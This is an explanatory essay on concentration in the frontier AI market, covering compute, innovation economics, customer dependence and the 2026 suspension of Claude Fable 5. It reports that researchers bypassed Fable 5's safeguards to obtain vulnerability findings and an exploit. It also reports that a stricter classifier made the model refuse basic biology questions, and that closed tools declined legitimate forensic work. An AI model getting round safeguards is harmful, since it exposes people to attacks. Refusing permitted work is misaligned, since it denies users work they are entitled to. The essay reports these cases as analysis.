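A leading developer has to book chips long before it knows how many it will need. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute deals, which run to 2036, total between $782 billion and $807 billion. Anthropic can leave most of them only in narrow circumstances, such as a serious breach by the supplier. Developers that run short can rent compute at short notice, but usually at a higher price. A newcomer would have to make similar commitments without comparable revenue.

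Anthropic has needed little of its investors' cash so far. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Customers now pay for much of its growth, an advantage that no new firm starts with.

Staff tend to go to the firms that have the chips. Korinek and Vipra argue that researchers want enough compute to do frontier work and strong colleagues to do it with, so a new laboratory must pay extra to attract them. They cite figures showing that 73% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 21% in 2004. This shift makes it harder for universities to train the next generation of researchers.

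But money can overcome both shortages. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model reached the top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra treat this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. The shortages still keep out nearly all newcomers, because few have billions of dollars.

### Feedback from users

A developer with more users receives more questions, corrections and complaints, and may be able to train on them. A better model then attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, works out when this loop tips a market towards one firm. The outcome depends on how strongly data from use improve the model, divided by how quickly those data go stale. Above a critical value of this ratio, the industry drifts towards natural monopoly even if no firm breaks competition law.

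The paper argues that the first large models, which learned mainly from fixed collections of public text, were below that value, and that developers would push the market above it as they rely more on human feedback and model-generated data. That conclusion depends on how much user data improve models. Korinek and Vipra thought such data were not the main source of quality gains. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that the loop can favour a lagging firm if each extra batch of data helps much less than the one before.

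The market's history gives the doubters some support. At the end of 2023, businesses were spending more on OpenAI's models than on any other firm's, and OpenAI probably had the most user data. Two years later, Anthropic had overtaken it in business spending on models, according to Menlo Ventures.

Customers can become locked in even if the developer learns nothing from them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a company that builds an application on a developer's AI model. The company's staff learn how the model fails and how to adapt it, and much of that knowledge is useless with a rival's model. If this learning is strong enough, the developer does best by charging a low fee at first, so that the company builds up experience and stays. The developer finds it harder to keep a company that can carry its experience over to another model.

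### Ownership of several layers

Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail and its office software. Economists call this vertical integration, and it can lower prices. Suppose the chips and power for one unit of AI use cost $2, and the number of units customers buy is 10 minus the price in dollars. A firm that makes both the chips and the model earns the most by charging $6, which sells 4 units for a profit of $16. If separate firms make the chips and the model, each adds its own profit margin. The chip maker earns the most by charging the AI laboratory $6, and the laboratory then charges customers $8. They sell 2 units and earn $12 in total.

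An integrated firm can also refuse chips, data or cloud capacity to its rivals, or offer them worse terms than it gives itself. Laboratories that don't own these things rely on companies that do. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic compute, resell its models and compete with it, and Amazon and Google are also investors in it. Anthropic has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. These companies could cut off Anthropic's compute or worsen its terms, but they would lose a large customer, and Amazon and Google would also reduce the value of their shares in Anthropic.

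Xu and colleagues find that a merger between an AI developer and a company that builds on its AI can help or harm customers, even when the firms exclude nobody. In their theoretical model, the merger removes the fee between the two, so the builder adapts the AI more and learns more. It also ties the builder to the in-house AI, even when a rival's might be cheaper to adapt. The merger makes customers better off if learning is strong but can make them worse off if it is weak.

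### Models that help to build the next model

The last mechanism could matter more than the others. If the leading firm's best model helps its researchers write code and run experiments, the firm may build its next model sooner and increase its lead. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. They argue that it could let one firm pull away from the rest, provided that further improvements don't become too much harder to find.

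In 2026 the nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't check how much of the speedup came from its models.

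Such a loop favours one firm only if its rivals lack tools of similar quality. A laboratory equips its competitors when it sells its best model, but not when it keeps the model for its own staff, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect to be the only firm with such a loop. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its business plan centres on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That suggests a race between several laboratories, which could all pull away from everyone else without any becoming a monopoly. If the leaders are moving twice as fast, the open-weight models' lag of about three months means a larger gap in ability than it used to.

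### What does scale provide?

Large firms can fund capability that small firms can't. The leading laboratories can spend billions of dollars a year on research compute, and their best models remain months ahead of the open-weight ones. Followers also benefit when they distil the leaders' models, so without large firms they might progress more slowly too. This benefit requires large firms but not a monopoly, since three companies already fund frontier models at the same time.

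Large scale also lowers the cost per use. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 201% of its revenue to 55% in a year, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Scale doesn't account for all of that drop, because dozens of developers entered the market during the same period and competed on price. Customers may not be paying less overall, since AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do.

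Only the saving from avoiding duplicate training runs requires one or two firms. In the example at 10 billion units, going from five firms to three would capture half of that saving, and at 100 billion units the saving would hardly matter.

Large firms can also pay for security and safety testing, though this doesn't mean they protect their models well. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic gave safety work 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July 2026. If that week was typical, the same share of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be about $356 million. Z.ai spent $312 million on everything in the first half of 2025. A large firm can therefore spend more on safety than a small firm spends in total, even if safety is a small share of the large firm's budget. Anthropic did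 not disclose its total safety spending, and it acknowledges in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and staff.

Size alone does not let a firm slow down. According to its prospectus, Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, but it also considers continuous releases necessary to stay competitive. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic won't slow down for long unless the whole industry does. Korinek and Vipra argue more generally that competition tempts developers to cut corners on safety research. The strongest safety argument for having only one or two firms is that a firm with no close rivals could slow down without losing its customers. But those customers would also have fewer alternatives if the firm neglected safety.

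Having few developers makes them easier to inspect. METR needed confidential data and staff interviews to assess Anthropic, and nobody could easily repeat that at each of the 47 developers the OECD counts. But Anthropic invited METR in and decided what to redact, and having fewer firms doesn't give inspectors a right of entry. Inspectors also benefit from comparing several firms, so a handful may be better than one.

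Some of these benefits could come from sharing compute. In *Neural Network Effects*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests government-funded compute to help smaller developers and universities. That would give them access to machines they could not buy, but if each still trained its own model, the training costs would be duplicated. To avoid that, the five firms in the example would have to share the training run as well. Each would pay $400 million towards it and $2 billion to serve its own customers, so they would match the single firm's cost of $1.20 a unit and still compete on price. One set of safety tests would cover all five, but they would all sell the same model with the same flaws, and customers would lose any benefit from having a choice of models.

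## Does concentration slow innovation among the firms that build models?

If five developers shared one training run, none could win customers by building a better model than the others. Competition to build better models may drive AI research, or it may use up the profits that pay for it. Economists have argued since the 1940s about which effect is stronger. AI products have improved very quickly with only a few firms in the lead, but nobody knows whether they would have improved faster with more.

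### A monopolist's reasons to invent

Suppose a firm without rivals earns $60 million a year from its model and would earn $100 million a year from a better one. The better model would replace the old one, so the firm would gain only $40 million a year. An outsider has no existing model to replace, so it would gain the full $100 million if it could take the whole market with the better model. If the research cost the equivalent of $70 million a year, only the outsider would do it.

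Kenneth Arrow worked out this "replacement effect" in 1962. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field by Gilbert (2006), explains that Arrow assumed a monopolist with no competition, an invention that lowered the cost of making an existing product, and an inventor who could keep copiers out forever. Gilbert adds that the result is less certain for new products, because a firm that already sells the old product can offer both at different prices and may earn more from the pair than a newcomer could earn by competing with the old one. AI developers sell older and smaller models alongside their best ones.

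Joseph Schumpeter reached nearly the opposite conclusion twenty years before Arrow. He thought firms pay for research because they expect a period of market power afterwards. If rivals could copy the better model at once and undercut one another until the price matched the running cost, the outsider would not earn its $100 million, so nobody would spend the $70 million. Governments accept this reasoning when they grant patents, which give inventors a temporary monopoly (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*).

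Arrow's argument is about what a firm earns before an invention, and Schumpeter's is about what it earns afterwards. Taken together, they imply that a firm gains most from research when it earns little now and expects to earn a lot if it succeeds.

A monopolist can also have reason to innovate because it fears losing its monopoly. Suppose it expects a newcomer to build the better model if it doesn't. The two would then share the market, with the newcomer earning $45 million a year and the old firm $30 million. Since the old firm would earn $100 million a year by building the model itself, the model is worth $70 million a year to it (100 − 30) and only $45 million to the newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the old firm will outbid the newcomer whenever a monopolist would earn more than two competitors combined. This is usually true because competition lowers prices.

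Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends the most is certain to get the invention. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* covers the case where research can fail. Until somebody succeeds, the old firm keeps earning its $60 million, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer earning nothing. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that inventors can sell their patents. If they can, whoever is best at research wins the race, and if that is a newcomer, the old firm can buy the patent. The market may then still end up with one seller, even though the newcomer made the invention.

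The leading AI developers resemble Gilbert and Newbery's threatened firm more than Arrow's unchallenged one, because they compete with each other and open-weight models are only months behind them.

Gilbert concludes from the theory that competition usually encourages research when inventors can exclude copiers and usually discourages it when they can't. AI developers can keep a training method secret for a while, but rivals can rediscover it or imitate the finished model by distillation. AI is therefore closer to the second case, in which large firms have the advantage. For example, a method that saves one cent per unit of use is worth $100 million to a firm that sells 10 billion units and $10 million to one that sells 1 billion. However, Gilbert found only modest support for this advantage in the studies of cost-saving methods he reviewed. He also found little evidence that concentrated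 markets produce more new products, and some evidence that competitive ones do.

### Why research may peak at middling competition

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined Arrow's and Schumpeter's effects in one model. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. A leader earns a high profit and its follower earns nothing. Two level firms each earn something in between, and they earn less the harder they compete. If a leader earns $100 million a year, the incentives look like this:

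| Competition between level firms | Each level firm earns | Gain from pulling ahead | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $40 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Moderate | $20 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Fierce | $5 million | $95 million | $5 million |

An industry keeps progressing only if firms that are level try to pull ahead and followers try to catch up. Under weak competition, level firms earn good profits, so they have little reason to pull ahead. Followers soon catch up, partly because they can copy, so firms are level most of the time. Under fierce competition, level firms try hard to pull ahead, but a follower gains almost nothing by catching up, because its rival will then compete with it on price. The industry therefore has one leader and one follower most of the time. Research is highest between these extremes, where neither step delays the other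 for long, so a graph of research against competition is an upside-down U. With different assumptions about copying and profits, the same model gives a curve that only rises or only falls.

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and measured competition by profit margins. Patenting peaked where firms kept about 5% of their sales as profit after capital costs. Because successful inventions can also change margins, they looked separately at changes in competition that had other causes, such as privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the opening of the European single market, and found a curve with a similar shape.

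Later studies have had mixed results. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, studies found inverted Us in Swiss, Dutch, French and South African data, but an American study associated more competition with less innovation and a Spanish one associated it with more. They judge that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that the relationship is positive more often than negative. The few studies of sudden changes in competition also conflict. One found that innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T, while another found that American cartels innovated more while they operated than after prosecutors suppressed them.

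It is hard to say where AI lies on this curve. Anthropic had no market power in the first half of 2025 by the margins that Aghion and colleagues used, when its compute bill exceeded its revenue. A year later, its high margin on serving customers suggested a lot of market power, though that margin leaves out the cost of research.

In the model, a leader also can't get more than one step ahead, so leaders do no research, whereas AI's leaders do a great deal. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a later version without that limit, in which competition can raise or lower innovation depending on how far apart the firms are. The original model still offers a hint about AI, because research in it peaks at a higher level of competition in industries where followers copy easily and firms stay close together, as they do in AI.

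### Prices and turnover in the AI market

The AI market's record looks like that of a competitive industry. The OECD's price index fell by nearly 80%, which means the price of a given level of ability halved about once a year. Prices fell in every part of the market, including coding and agents. As the number of developers on the OECD's price-performance frontier grew from two to eight, both big technology companies and specialist laboratories lost their places on it within months.

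A firm in that position has a strong reason to keep improving its models. But cheaper chips and better software would lower prices under most market structures, and a developer that falls behind the frontier can return to it with its next model. So the lead can change often even if it only passes among the same few firms.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied what customers bought, using daily prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. Some of this data came from archived copies of its web pages. They matched the models to Artificial Analysis's ability scores and added company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service for July 2023 to June 2025. Fradkin also works at Amazon and two of his coauthors work at Microsoft; both companies sell access to AI models.

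In December 2025 the ten most-used models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its tokens, up from about 30% for the same ten in September. None of the ten was available in February. The leading company also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at half early in the year, Google's later passed 40%, and xAI took usage from both after releasing a coding model in August. Over two years, the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold.

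These figures describe the most active part of the market, where software developers can switch models by editing a line of code. Demirer and colleagues also found that competition was much stronger among open-weight models than among closed ones. The number of model developers on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, but the number making closed models stayed at 10 from April onwards. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same ability score, yet handled about a quarter of the tokens in December. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations and open-weight models in 10.5%. Developers of closed models compete mostly by launching a better model at the old price, as Anthropic did when it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet.

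Customers also switch developers less than the turnover of models suggests. Anthropic's new Sonnet models drew their users mostly from older Sonnets. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of an economists' workshop, reports more generally that demand for a new model rarely comes from a rival developer's users. By mid-2025, about half of the businesses that Demirer and colleagues studied used more than one model, up from a quarter two years earlier. But most of those sent over 90% of their work to a single model and seem to have been trying out the others. Businesses that use both OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be less likely to switch between them than the overlap suggests.

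### The argument that AI is not heading for monopoly

In the law-review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that this competition will last. The most expensive part of the market is the race to have the best model in the world, and a firm that accepts being about six months behind can compete for far less. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. They write that nineteenth-century railways would not have been a troublesome monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved that often, because a competitor could soon have built its own line cheaply.

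A second saving for followers comes from how slowly performance grows with compute. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute. Suppose performance is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1. Doubling performance would then take about a thousand times as much compute, but a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach about 80% of the leader's performance.

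Goldstein and Salib also think training costs are small relative to the market. They put OpenAI's costs at about $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, against more than $10 billion of revenue. They don't expect user data to entrench the leaders either, because developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The results depend on the quality of the problems that engineers build, and a firm can build good ones without many users. Google's history supports their view. In 2017 Google had just invented the design behind today's language models and had the money and computers to exploit it, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook the company.

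Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power helps innovation. Firms at the frontier can earn extra profits for a few months, which rewards them for taking risks. Cheaper followers then compete those profits away, so the leaders have to innovate again. Goldstein and Salib suggest that today's concentration "might be near-optimal", and they advise governments against setting the prices and quality of AI models as they do for utilities. Experts disagree about which research will succeed, so Goldstein and Salib think many companies must be free to try large, risky projects, most of which will fail.

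The argument is persuasive about models that followers can already see, but weaker at the frontier. The falling cost applies to a fixed level of ability, while the leaders keep raising that level and spending more to do so, as Anthropic's growing compute bill shows. Followers also have to pay for more than the final training run. Goldstein and Salib contrast the $100 million cost of GPT-4 with about $5 million for DeepSeek V3, and concede that the second figure leaves out the research behind it. They answer that anyone can now repeat the recipe, which is true of V3 but doesn't cover the cost of the next discovery.

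Followers also can't copy a model that its developer keeps for internal use. If Anthropic and OpenAI hold back more of their best models, their lead and the extra profits that Goldstein and Salib welcome might last much longer than a few months.

The analysis leaves out the markets for chips and cloud computing, and so the effects of one company owning several layers of the AI supply chain, both for clarity and because those effects are hard to predict. Google's ownership of its own chips, for example, has weakened Nvidia's hold on the chip market. But concentration is greatest in the layers left out. The claim that AI is near the best level of concentration for innovation is a guess. Aghion and colleagues' work gives a reason to expect innovation to peak at some level of concentration, but nobody has measured how far AI is from that level.

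### Partnerships, purchases and research directions

A market with several strong developers can still have too few independent ones. The OECD's economists think partnerships with the leading chip and cloud companies could give a handful of firms a lasting advantage. A cloud company that invests in a laboratory might offer it scarce chips first, or get its models before other clouds do. A laboratory with exclusive rights to a valuable dataset could keep rivals from training on it. The OECD lists these as risks and does not show that any has reduced innovation.

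The clearest evidence on partnerships concerns prices. Demirer and colleagues found that cloud companies selling the same closed model nearly all charged the same price, probably because their contracts required it. Prices for the same open-weight model, which any company with enough chips can offer, varied widely, and competition between sellers pushed them down. Partnerships therefore widened access to closed models without creating price competition.

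Exclusive deals have also loosened. For most of 2025, Azure sold OpenAI's models and the Amazon and Google clouds sold Anthropic's, but by the end of the year Azure sold both. Goldstein and Salib point out that investments by established companies helped the start-ups challenge those companies, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate.

A firm that buys a start-up may shelve an invention the start-up would have developed. In the earlier example, the old firm earns $60 million a year. Suppose a newcomer would have to spend the equivalent of $42 million a year to develop its better model. The newcomer would go ahead, because it would earn $45 million a year, and the old firm's income would fall to $30 million. If the old firm bought the newcomer first, developing the model would add only $40 million a year to its income, less than the development cost, so it would shelve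 the model. It would still pay up to $30 million a year for the newcomer to avoid losing that income, and the newcomer would accept anything above the $3 million a year it could make alone.

The sale can help innovation when research is cheaper. If development cost $30 million a year, the old firm would buy the newcomer and build the model, and the newcomer could get up to $40 million instead of the $15 million it would have made by competing. The hope of such a sale encourages people to found start-ups. Griffith and Van Reenen report that venture capitalists are now more likely to plan for a start-up's sale to a technology giant than for a stock market listing.

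Large companies can also hire away a start-up's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI, a developer of language models, and paid to license its technology. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger but cleared it, because it did not regard Inflection as a strong competitor. That is a reasonable way to judge whether customers lost a good alternative, but not whether Inflection would have become one.

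The evidence that concentration narrows research is the weakest. Goldstein and Salib observe that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all came from the same approach, a language model improved by reinforcement learning. Demirer and colleagues' chart of the most capable models shows a large jump with OpenAI's o1, followed by several other models of the same kind. A few similar firms may be exploring too few ideas, or the approach may just have worked and everybody adopted it. Open-weight developers adopted it too, so concentration can't be the whole explanation. The products still differ, but models from the same line of research can suit different customers. On OpenRouter, Google's models led in just over half of the categories of use in late 2025, while programmers had preferred Anthropic's until xAI's coding model arrived.

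### The missing comparison

The three leading firms' combined share of American businesses' spending on models rose between 2023 and 2025. Over much of the same period, prices fell steeply and models improved, so concentration by this measure did not stop innovation. It may still have slowed innovation, because investment was growing and chips were improving quickly, and either could have hidden the slowdown.

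To separate these causes, researchers would need to see the same industry with more leaders. The break-up of AT&T came close to allowing this for telephones, because the government ordered the change and researchers could compare innovation before and after. No government has broken up an AI laboratory, and even a break-up would leave part of the question open, because economists measure innovation by patents, prices and test scores, which don't capture methods that nobody funded.

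## What happens to people who build on or study models they do not control?

Most companies that use AI never train a model and instead build on somebody else's. This gives them abilities they could not afford to create, but the developer can raise the model's price, alter it or withdraw it, even if competition keeps improving it. Academic researchers face a similar trade-off, but they often also need to look inside the model.

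### How customers come to depend on a provider

Suppose a small company sells software that uses a closed model, through an API, to draft replies to insurance claims. If adapting the software to another model would cost $50,000, the provider could raise the company's annual bill by almost $50,000 before switching would pay for itself within a year.

Developers of closed models rarely change their list prices, but customers' costs can still rise. Vercel runs a gateway that passes software developers' requests to many firms' models. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the price paid per token for closed frontier models rose about 12% in June 2026, possibly in part because customers chose more expensive models.

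A provider can also change a model that its customers have built on. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), an essay adapted from a speech at the European Parliament, gives the example of GPT-3.5. Hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the model's endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts have for years forbidden customers to use their models' output to train competing models. The insurance company can sell its software, but it can't freely use the answers it has paid for to build a general model that would replace the provider's. Courts may or may not enforce such a term. Anthropic also built a similar limit into Claude Fable 5, making the model give worse answers at release to questions about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Unlike the contract term,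 which restrains only customers who want to compete, this limit also affects a student who wants to learn how training works.

The provider may also start selling what its customers sell. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, describes a case from Mozilla's research involving harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and remember its work. An outside developer's harness beat a laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months the laboratory had rebuilt its harness around its newest model and overtaken the best outside harness.

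An AI lab that also sells tools knows about its next model before rival toolmakers do, and pays less than they do to run it. At Anthropic's average margin in the first half of 2026, a rival toolmaker paid $1 for computing that cost Anthropic about 15 cents. The advantage is smaller when chips are scarce, because Anthropic's own tools use computing capacity it could otherwise sell. Still, more than 80% of spending on coding agents through Vercel's gateway in July went to Anthropic, which sells its own coding agent.

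### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with strong safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners who use it to find and fix software flaws. Customers took up Fable 5 quickly, and within four days Vercel's gateway was handling 22 requests to it for every 100 to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's established model.

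Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, he ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

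The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The developer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and its requests began to fail at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). He got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead.

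The government never published a full explanation. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of the letter, reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability and said it had damaged the government's trust.

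In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass was trivial, little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if officials recalled every model with a weakness this narrow. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

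Anthropic later tested the claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to reverse the ban. They argued that it took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

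The tests covered one reported bypass, so they don't rule out a worse one. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find one.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The department used a power from a 2018 export law, and an expert told Reuters that it had never used that power before. Export rules were written for things that cross a border, but Fable 5 stayed on servers while customers sent it questions. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. Other agencies did not review the order beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

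On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed.

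Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then went to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions.

### A single point of failure

The insurance company's software would have stopped working that evening if it relied on Fable 5 and had no substitute ready. It would also have stopped if the company that ran the model had lost its servers or its government's permission. Some companies may not have known they were exposed, because their software automatically adopted the newest model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for such software.

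The usual protection against an outage is a second supplier, but it works only if the two don't fail together. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of a long outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. But if 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a government order that would shut down both suppliers at once, the chance that both fail rises to about 2.1%, more than eight times as high.

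That risk is realistic for a company whose main and backup models are both American and closed. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. Older models from both companies stayed available, so customers lost only the newest capability. That was a nuisance for most Fable 5 users, but it was worse for the defenders using Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), its removal weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

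The immediate cause was government power, not concentration. Lutnick could have sent the same letter to one of fifty equal competitors, and that firm's customers would have lost their model just as fast. The letter cut off access worldwide because the model was closed and nobody outside Anthropic's control was running a copy, so the company could turn it off for everyone.

Concentration made the damage harder to repair, because few other firms had models as good. It also makes such orders easier to repeat, because Washington would need to write to only three firms to reach the suppliers that, by Menlo Ventures' estimate, receive 88% of what American businesses spend on models through APIs. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

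The ability to switch a model off quickly is also one of the main arguments for keeping it closed. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, the five-hour shutdown would have been a success, and nobody could have done the same with published weights. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, replies in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people to fear were never customers. His reply is too strong, since criminals can open accounts too, but it applies to anyone who can get a similar model elsewhere. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 one day after the shutdown and presented the ban as proof that nobody could rely on American models. Z.ai's shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

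Vercel's data show how quickly customers can switch models. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that daily use of Fable 5 returned almost exactly to its level before the ban, but that nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days before the shutdown, so most teams had not had a chance to try it. The figures therefore don't show how many of the original users left for good.

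### Access for chosen partners

Mythos 5 was never on general sale. Anthropic chose its first partners, and during the suspension the government decided which of them could return and whom to add. Releasing a model only to customers the developer trusts is called selective access. OpenAI did the same in April with GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026).

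A developer may have good reasons to give only selected partners access to a model. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers, so it makes sense to give the people who maintain important software a head start. Their repairs also protect people without access to the model. If the developer would otherwise keep the model entirely in-house, even the partners' rivals might be better off with selective access.

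The OECD's economists cite Mythos as an example of how early partnerships can harm competition, by giving established companies an undue advantage and making it costly for them to change supplier later. Suppose two firms sell security audits, and only one has the model and can find in a day what takes the other a week. That firm can charge less or promise more, and customers may have signed long contracts by the time the other gets a similar model. For Mythos Preview, the wait for a similar model was about five months.

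Large firms are more likely to be partners because they maintain the software that most needs protection. They may also gain a say in the rules. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. Anthropic invited other developers to join, but the first drafters include three companies that sell competing models.

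The OECD's economists describe this as a risk and have not measured any loss to excluded firms. Selective access is likely to give a small advantage if a general release follows within weeks, and a large one if the best models never go on sale.

### What researchers can't do through an API

University researchers are at a disadvantage even when they have full access to a service. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, and that the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average academic one. Size is only a rough guide to computing power, and the figures predate ChatGPT. Since then the leading laboratories' spending on compute has grown to billions of dollars a year.

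Few universities can train a frontier model, so most researchers study models that others have made. An API is enough for some of that work. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions to measure its accuracy, its political leanings or how often it refuses. But some research needs the weights:

- To find out how a model reaches an answer, researchers record the numbers passing through its layers and change some of them to see what happens. An API normally returns only the finished text.
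- To test how easily somebody could remove a model's safeguards, they retrain it on harmful examples. Some providers let customers retrain closed models, but only within the provider's own rules.
- To repeat an experiment years later, they need exactly the same model. A provider can alter or retire a closed one at any time.

Fable 5 shows how serious the last problem can be. A study that began on 10 June would have stopped two days later. If it had resumed in July, the same questions might have been subject to a stricter classifier, and Opus 4.8 might have answered some of them. Anthropic tells users when that happens, so a researcher could remove those answers, but the two halves of the study would still not be comparable.

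Closed models may also refuse legitimate work. After a breach at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, closed American tools declined to analyse the attacker's code, according to The Next Web. Investigators instead used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

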